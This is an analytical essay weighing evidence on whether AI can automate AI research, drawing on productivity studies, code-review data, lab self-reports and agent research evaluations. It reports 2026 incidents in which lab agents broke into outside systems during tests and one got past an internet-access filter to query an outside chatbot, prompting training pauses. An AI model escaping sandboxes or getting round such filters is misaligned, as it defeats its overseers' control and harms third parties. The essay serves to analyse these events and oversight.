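Narayanan has more recently disputed the earlier links as well. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research and development work AI does at various levels of automation, and people began interpreting it as a sign of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan, who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, replied with a list of distinctions, using "not equal" signs. He argued that delegating a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, and that automating tasks isn't the same as automating a process. Automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress, faster progress isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement, and self-improvement doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion.

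His main evidence is software engineering. A year earlier, he says, many people expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. AI now writes roughly that much of the code on many teams, but they still need engineers, they ship software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He thinks we should expect the same for AI research by default.

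The forecasters already accept that automating tasks doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. In their own model, a hundredfold speed-up in coding gives only a fivefold speed-up in research. Their forecast requires only some speed-up from coding, followed by AI that can also choose experiments. Narayanan's precedent is evidence that the speed-up from coding alone may be smaller than they think. It is weaker evidence about AI that replaces the researcher's judgement, because nobody has yet automated the equivalent judgement in software engineering.

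Based on that judgement, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. People would then remain a bottleneck even if every task were automated. The forecasters can't accept this, because a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, leaves no such gap for people to fill. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the same Anthropic chart and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, which makes sense only if automating the tasks also removes the work between them. The top level on Anthropic's chart, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at 0%.

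He has another reason to doubt that more productive researchers mean faster progress. By most measures, he says, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down. AI may make this worse, since people who use the same models will tend towards the same ideas. He admits it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies. He also sets aside his own group's experiments, in which AI agents lacked creativity and judgement, because AI might soon overcome those limits. His argument therefore rests on how research works as a collective activity rather than on what today's AI can't do.

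He also sees risk in the loop. He says the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and that "full RSI" is where that control can break. He thinks a closed loop, with no people in it, is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or compute thresholds. He also welcomes a statement from OpenAI that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. He still doesn't expect the loop to produce superintelligence because, as he and Kapoor have argued all along, the bottlenecks are external. But he now wants governments to watch for a closed loop, which the essay covered in four sentences.

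## Do the frictions that slow other organisations apply inside an AI lab?

The forecasters' argument depends on AI companies using each new model to work on the next one almost at once. If a lab adopted AI as slowly as a hospital does, a self-improvement loop would be slow too. Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence for slow adoption from places like hospitals, courts and insurers. Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, objects that these are the most conservative adopters and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace.

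He argues briefly that labs are different because they face little regulation, their staff are extremely good at using AI, and no particular obstacle keeps them from using the newest models. As evidence, he cites a TIME article on how Anthropic uses its own technology. He also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the ability to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI. Altman's remark shows that a lab wants to use AI this way, which was not in dispute.

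Alexander is surely right that labs adopt AI quickly. It is harder to say how much faster they work as a result, and ordinary software companies are a useful but imperfect guide.

### Regulation, safety and reliability

Regulation, one of the limits on adoption that Narayanan lists in his slides, barely affects a lab's own use of AI. "AI as Normal Technology" gives two examples of such regulation: the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. Rules like these exist because of how a system affects patients, defendants or customers. A model that writes training code for the lab's own researchers involves no patients and no device that needs approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this, since they describe software engineering in general as having very few regulatory barriers.

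Safety concerns slow an AI lab in some of its work but not most of it. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital can't improve such a tool by letting it fail quickly, because its failures harm patients. Most mistakes in an AI lab do far less harm. If an agent writes a bad training script, the team loses some chip time on a small experiment, and researchers expect most small experiments to fail anyway. But an error in the final training run can waste months of work and an enormous amount of compute. Agents that do things nobody authorised are also dangerous, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work because of them.

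The gap between capability and reliability matters less when the user is an expert who can throw away bad output. In *SWE-chat*, a dataset of open-source developers' conversations with coding agents, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in what the developers saved. That rate would be far too low for a consumer product, but a researcher who gets a draft in two minutes might find it acceptable. Unreliability therefore doesn't keep labs from using AI, though it adds to the work of checking, because researchers have to read each draft to know whether to keep it.

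### How much of the code AI writes

AI companies usually report their own use of AI as the share of code it writes. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code accepted into the shared codebase, so the figure excludes drafts that staff discarded. This is a different measure from Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads. On an earnings call in October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Alexander quotes a 2025 figure of 30% for Microsoft.

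These figures come from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can't check them. The companies also don't all count the same thing. "New code" and "merged code" can differ a good deal, and a line that an engineer has half rewritten could be counted as written by either the AI or the engineer. Companies' accounts of what their agents did can also leave out a lot. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines by Google's own account, that Google didn't define what would have counted as human intervention, and that it hadn't released the prompt or the code.

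We can infer little about speed from the share of code that AI writes, even if that share is measured accurately. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that developers who adopt every generation of AI coding tools produce about 17 times as many lines of code. If such a developer still typed as much as before, AI would be writing 94% of the code. A high share can mean that AI has replaced typing, that there is much more code, or both.

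The share of code written by AI no longer distinguishes labs from other keen adopters either, though labs may have reached high shares first. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the code submissions at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software, according to the company's own labels. We should therefore look at what happened to output at companies where AI writes nearly all the code.

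### The software precedent

Narayanan wrote in a September 2026 post that software teams ship only moderately faster with AI, and that he expects the same of AI research. He also lists poor code quality, trouble with long-term maintenance and burnout as drawbacks.

He and Kapoor had explained why in June, in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A software team decides what to build, writes it, and then tests it and answers for the result. AI has shortened the writing but left the other two stages largely unchanged, and both need people who understand the system deeply. Writing code was never the bottleneck, they say, citing a 2019 review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. Instant coding would make a developer at the bottom of that range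 about 10% faster, and one at the top about two and a half times as fast.

Demirer and colleagues tested something close to this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, where most open-source programmers store and share their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

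| What they counted | Output, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues think this is because each step combines the AI's output with human effort, and one is a poor substitute for the other. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. At 0.25, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount without more human work.

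They then looked at whether people used the extra software. More new apps appeared on Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome Web Store, with little change on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of the new apps never attracted even a modest number of users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps weren't much good or people need time to discover them.

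This is good evidence for Narayanan's claim about software, but an AI lab differs from these developers in important ways. The largest drop comes at the start, between lines of code and files changed, and a lab may well see this too. But the later drops, from pull requests to projects and then to releases, come on the way to publishing a product, and most research code never becomes a product. An experiment may need to run only once, for the four people who wrote it, so it doesn't need installation instructions or customers. Demirer and colleagues also say that their data don't cover enterprise and internal-only software, which is most of what a lab's researchers write.

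Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking that the "decide" layer resists automation also fit research less well. They say that deciding what to build means considering users' needs, market signals, an organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Someone deciding whether to test a new training method needs to know what earlier experiments found, and most of that is recorded on the lab's own computers. Priorities still matter, because somebody has to decide who gets the chips. Their argument that judgement moves upwards might also apply, since once AI can choose between small experiments, people will spend their time choosing between research programmes. But how well the "decide" layer resists automation depends much more on AI's research ability in a lab than in a company that has to please customers.

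The precedent shows that automating nearly all the typing in a process can make the process only a little faster, but the 30% increase in releases isn't a forecast for AI research. A lab would speed up more if its remaining steps were short, or if AI could do them too.

### Learning to use it

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to take a long time to learn new tools. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes this learning from institutional change, which often needs many people to agree. Air traffic control, its example of institutional change, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. A lab doesn't have this problem, because a few managers can reorganise its work. Its staff also have a head start in learning, since they build the tools and can use them before anyone else.

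But learning took time even at a company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the whole research and development organisation a goal of doubling productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The data include records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and logs of when each developer started using AI and how much they used it.

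The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The email itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, until it had doubled after about nine months. Managers gained the most, perhaps because some returned to writing code.

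How much of the doubling came from AI is less certain, because other things changed at the company over the same months and developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues' main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46, based on comparing each developer's output before and after and adjusting for whatever affected everyone in a given month. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at around 15%, and one of those results could be due to chance, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also checked whether developers had gamed the target by splitting up their work, but pull requests got bigger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

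The result is mixed for the forecasters. A doubling is more than "moderate", and the gain was still growing when the study ended. Labs may well be further along, because their staff started earlier. But nine months is a long time in the forecasters' scenario, where a new generation of AI arrives every few months. If users need most of a year to get the full benefit of AI tools, lab staff will still be learning to use one model when the next arrives. He et al. can't separate learning from improvement in the models, since both happened over the same months. Better models might also require less learning, particularly if an agent does whole tasks and the developer only has to describe them.

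Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so very little of its code can be old by this measure. Google has a great deal of old code, but its AI researchers may not need to touch much of it. Old code probably slows a young lab less than it slows the typical company.

### Who reads the code

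In most software companies, a second person reviews each change before it goes into the shared code. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The company kept up by relying less on human review and more on AI review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable changes by the same person to get from their first human review to the shared code.

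A company can partly remove this friction by deciding to care less about it. At this company, the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and so did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures would miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so the flat figures rule out only a sudden collapse in quality.

Other programmers have the same trouble. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI to help review code found it useful but were no less likely to have difficulty keeping up. Some organisations have given up human review altogether. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

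Some direct evidence comes from AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, and that rate hardly changed. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

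Public repositories are a rough proxy for frontier labs, where the important code is secret and AI probably writes far more than 17% of it. Still, code from the people who have automated most gets the least human attention. If labs follow the same pattern, they will stop doing much of their review, so it won't slow them down for long.

Skipping code review may create a risk for an AI lab that an ordinary company doesn't face. When an app has a bug, a customer eventually complains. An error in the code for an experiment can produce a plausible wrong answer that nobody notices, and the team might then use weeks of compute on an idea that never worked. A lab that skips review can start its experiments sooner, but it may learn less from each one.

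### Chips

The companies in these studies rent AI by the token, the unit of text that models read and write, and they can always buy more. At He and colleagues' company, which sells customer-support software, spending on Anthropic's Claude Code tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew only about 1.7 times, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even so, $856 a month is small next to an engineer's salary.

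A frontier lab's agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, train the next model or serve customers. Even if the agents use only 5% of the compute, as the forecasters suppose, they lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run by writing experiments faster. Compute is a harder limit than human attention, because a tired reviewer can approve a change without reading it but a lab can't get a result without running the experiment. Software companies hardly face this limit. Smaller experiments and better choices about which to run would ease it, and much of the argument about the strength of the loop is over how much they would help.

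### The pauses of 2026

When Alexander wrote his reply in the summer of 2025, it was reasonable to say that nothing in particular kept labs from using their latest models, but a year later the labs themselves had found a reason not to.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found its own models breaching other organisations during tests, and wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training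 environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. An AI needs tools to do research, because it has to write files, launch jobs and read the results, so a lab can't use its best models as research agents during such a pause.

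"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't list a friction quite like this one. A hospital is slow to adopt AI because the AI might be wrong about a patient, whereas OpenAI stopped because its agents were capable enough to escape the environments it had put them in. This friction could grow as models improve, while those from learning curves and unreliable output should shrink. The friction from capable agents also most affects the newest models, which Alexander expects labs to use first.

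The August pauses don't refute the forecast. They lasted only weeks, and much of the labs' other work presumably went on. The forecasters could also point out that a lab behind in a race has strong reasons to keep its pauses short, and that they set their dates assuming nobody would slow down on purpose. But that assumption failed, at least briefly, at two of the leading companies in the same summer.

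### Oversight on purpose

Narayanan and Kapoor would like some of these frictions to stay. They write that even if the technical barriers go away, people don't have to cede control, because norms, law and policy can keep humans accountable for what AI does. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting. Narayanan has since applied the idea to AI research in a September post as aisnakeoil, where he says that people needn't be involved in every task as long as they can oversee the process at enough points.

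The usual objection is that supervision costs too much, and that companies that skip it will beat those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases go viral because they are unusual. They admit that supervising agents is tiring, citing the developer Simon Willison, who says it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. They also say that one of the most critical gaps in the data is whether poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes tasks is becoming more common.

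The studies of code review fill a little of that gap, and they don't support the crane operator analogy. Human reading of code fell at one company because there was too much to read, though the company had announced no plan to reduce it. It is lowest among the AI developers who seem to run the most agents. Neither finding is about high-stakes work, and a lab might guard its main training run far more carefully than its everyday code. But when people can't keep up, they have mostly let the AI go ahead without them. If labs do the same, human oversight will slow them down only where they have decided in advance to require it.

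## Can AI agents do AI research on their own?

Some AI research has a clear measure of success. An engineer who wants a training program to run faster can time it before and after each change, and an AI agent can keep trying and timing changes all night. Other research is open-ended. Someone studying why a model's personality shifts during training has to decide what to measure, whether a disappointing first result means the idea is wrong or just the test was poor, and when the answer is good enough to stop.

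AI agents have quickly become very good at research tasks that have a score, but they have done much worse in careful tests of open-ended research. The forecasters' prediction requires agents that can do both, because a superhuman AI researcher has to choose the experiments as well as run them.

### Research with a score

In 2025, AI agents could hardly run an experiment from start to finish, completing only 0.5% of those in *EXP-Bench* (2025), a set of 461 tasks from 51 leading AI papers. Agents have since improved a lot on tests of this general kind. CORE-Bench, which Narayanan and Kapoor helped build, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

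Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark collects many results like these in *Automating AI Research* (2026). In one test, Anthropic has each new version of Claude speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up was 2.9 times in May 2025, 16.5 times that November and 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Agents do less well at improving a model's answers than at speeding up its training. In PostTrainBench, agents fine-tune small models, giving them further training for particular skills. The best agents scored 25 to 28% in April, while versions made by professional researchers scored 51%.

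The most ambitious example is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study that Chen, Wen and Kirchner carried out in Anthropic's fellows programme. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, such as deceiving people, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agent used the score to decide what to try next.

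The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90%, the method scores 75%, because it gained 30 of a possible 40 points. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 80% on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get zero overall, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. They also disqualified methods that made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

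The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

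Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't improve it, while the agents saw the score after every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, it is probably partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. A person with 150 attempts and a score after each would presumably have done better too. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so no lab would pay a person to make 150 attempts at a problem like this.

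Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, and choosing a direction seems like that kind of work. But the agents didn't seem to need help choosing one when they had a good score to guide them.

However, people chose the ten problems, and picked and validated the benchmarks used to score the agents' work. The choice of benchmarks mattered a lot, because when the agents could optimise only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

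### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer. They call this a shadow evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", conceived the project. The team disclose that some of them are known for thinking that self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon.

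Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answers. Another way to test an agent is to submit its papers to a conference, and some AI-written papers have been accepted. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist passed review at a workshop. But conference review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in the field, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

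Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse, but not when the difference is harmless.

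Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer and start helper agents. It had $3,000 of model credit, a separate budget for chips to run experiments, and full web access. The team gave it five days, then extended that to six, and it could check its remaining time and money at any time. It could also ask a helper agent to review its draft as a NeurIPS referee would, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

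The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve collaborators, and nearly all who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

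The original authors rejected both papers.

| What the original authors graded | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

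Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' opening ideas resembled their own early ones. The Personas agent also found that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly, which the team thought potentially interesting. But David Africa, who reviewed that paper, wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that failed.

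### Where the agents went wrong

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

The agents were also uncreative when something went wrong. Their AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

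The third failure was that the agents didn't start again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it stuck with arguing that the alarm couldn't be built. The team point out that their design may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

The agents also used their resources badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. It finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent, and the TabPFN agent finished with 59% unspent. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human writing how long a task should take, and don't account for their ability to revise a paper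 hundreds of times in an afternoon.

Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread. Each agent could get one paid review from the best outside tool, and one agent never used it.

The drift and the wasted budgets look fixable, because better training or a better program around the model could keep an agent aware of the page limit and the time. Poor judgement matters more for the forecasters. The agents were good at coming up with ideas but bad at deciding what it meant when a test of an idea failed.

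### How much two papers can tell us

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. The new agent found a real dataset to test on, something the first agent had mostly avoided doing, but its experiments were again too small to settle anything, and it contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly a hundred hours left.

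The evidence is limited to five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem, but the grades were so low that neither bias seems likely to have changed the verdict. The team has published the reviews, along with the agent's work for the Personas paper, which is now public, so others can judge.

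Also, nobody gave a capable human researcher the same question, six days and $3,000 for comparison. Most people would struggle to produce a good conference paper in that time, and the original authors took months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they asked the agents to answer only one question from each paper, that the original authors helped set the budgets, and that the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not the number. This is a persuasive explanation of why the papers were bad, but it doesn't show how far the agents fell short of a typical researcher with the same time and budget. A lab deciding whether to use the agents would want to know that.

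The result could also go out of date quickly. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, the same model wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the authors. With reasoning on, the papers were noticeably better but had the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and the team is still trying to get fuller access. Independent tests may therefore miss the models that matter most to this argument.

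The team did use Fable 5 for one related job, improving the program around the agents after the pilots failed. In this very small-scale attempt at self-improvement, the model made sweeping changes based on a single example and missed the underlying problems. Anthropic's limits on the model might have contributed to these mistakes.

### What the labs report about themselves

Labs can see how their newest models perform on real research, but they choose what to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic released its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can do most of a task from a high-level prompt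 while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so AI was collaborating on most of the work it didn't lead, and none of the work was at AL5.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but the index measures who does the work, not how good the work is or how much it matters. The agents in the shadow evaluations also did most of a task from a high-level prompt, and their papers were no use to anyone. Anthropic's staff probably wouldn't keep delegating work if the results were that poor, so a good deal of the 26% is likely useful. It could still consist mostly of tasks where success is easy to check.

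The zero at AL5 is also hard to interpret. To reach AL5, an AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved. A lab that requires a person to approve every deployment would score zero at AL5 no matter how capable its models were. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that the company plans to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, which should make figures like these easier to check.

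Eleven days before Anthropic made its claim, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI is therefore giving itself about eighteen months to move from well-specified to open-ended research.

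OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by type of work. Over the previous six months, a person had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

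The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam examined these figures in a September guest post on Noah Smith's economics blog. He reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take roughly fifteen minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on METR's coding tasks at a length of about three hours. Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would reach that rate at about four hours, based on its scores on other benchmarks. AI 2027 had forecast about eleven hours for July 2026, which is 44 times the fifteen minutes Naam reports for OpenAI's agents.

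Naam admits that the comparison isn't like for like, and it probably overstates the gap. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while a busy researcher may type one vague sentence and correct the agent as it works. Researchers may also intervene because they have changed their minds, rather than because the agent has failed. The fifteen-minute figure also depends heavily on the 80% success threshold. The unaided success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 86% for the shortest tasks to below 50% for tasks of four to eight hours. With a 50% threshold, the same data could give a horizon of hours.

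The lack of a trend is harder to explain. Naam reports that July's results were about the same as the average for January to July, even though benchmark scores rose quickly over that period. OpenAI says that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally increased over those months, but those rates include tasks where people helped. Researchers may have been giving the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some progress. Otherwise, the agents got better at doing research with human help but hardly improved at doing it alone.

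### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the present weakness will disappear suddenly, as it did in mathematics. In a passage that Smith quotes on Noahpinion, he says that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, referring to OpenAI's reported proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He argues that wherever AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, it goes from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research has the same properties. Much of it, in his view, consists of pursuing ideas that others have left unexplored, through persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

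The results on tasks with a score fit this description well. Chen and colleagues' agents tested each idea with about half an hour of training, kept going through roughly 150 ideas, and beat the experts. Patel's analogy describes that sort of research almost literally.

This kind of training works less well for open-ended research, where checking is slow and expensive. A computer can check a competitive programming answer in seconds, but each shadow evaluation took six days, thousands of dollars and a careful reading by an expert. Training a model on thousands of them would be impractical. The Navier–Stokes problem was famous, and mathematicians had stated exactly what would count as a solution. An AI that solves such a problem shows extraordinary ability, but it hasn't had to decide which problem was worth solving. The TabPFN agent also had a clearly worded question, but it failed on the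 choices the question left open.

A reliable automatic judge of research would turn open-ended research into the kind of problem on which AI has improved abruptly, because a lab could use the judge's verdicts as the score for training agents. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers criticised the agents' two papers fairly well even though the agents couldn't write better ones, so AI may be able to recognise good research before it can produce it. The evidence is thin, however. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewers also gave fatal objections about the same prominence as trivial ones, so an agent trained on their reviews might mostly learn to fix trivial problems.

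The forecasters could instead argue that labs can manage without much open-ended research. Clark suspects that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but he doesn't think it has to. He says most AI progress comes from making systems bigger and fixing what breaks, and that ideas like the transformer come along only occasionally. He gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended, so their result may be about a skill that labs seldom need.

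Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that gains on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress. In AI as Normal Technology, they add that other bottlenecks may appear only after today's are gone. For instance, few people saw how important good training environments would be until labs started relying on them. Clark doesn't claim that uncreative AI would be enough for the forecasters' scenario either. He expects it to advance the field more slowly than AI with new ideas would.

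## How strong the feedback loop has to be

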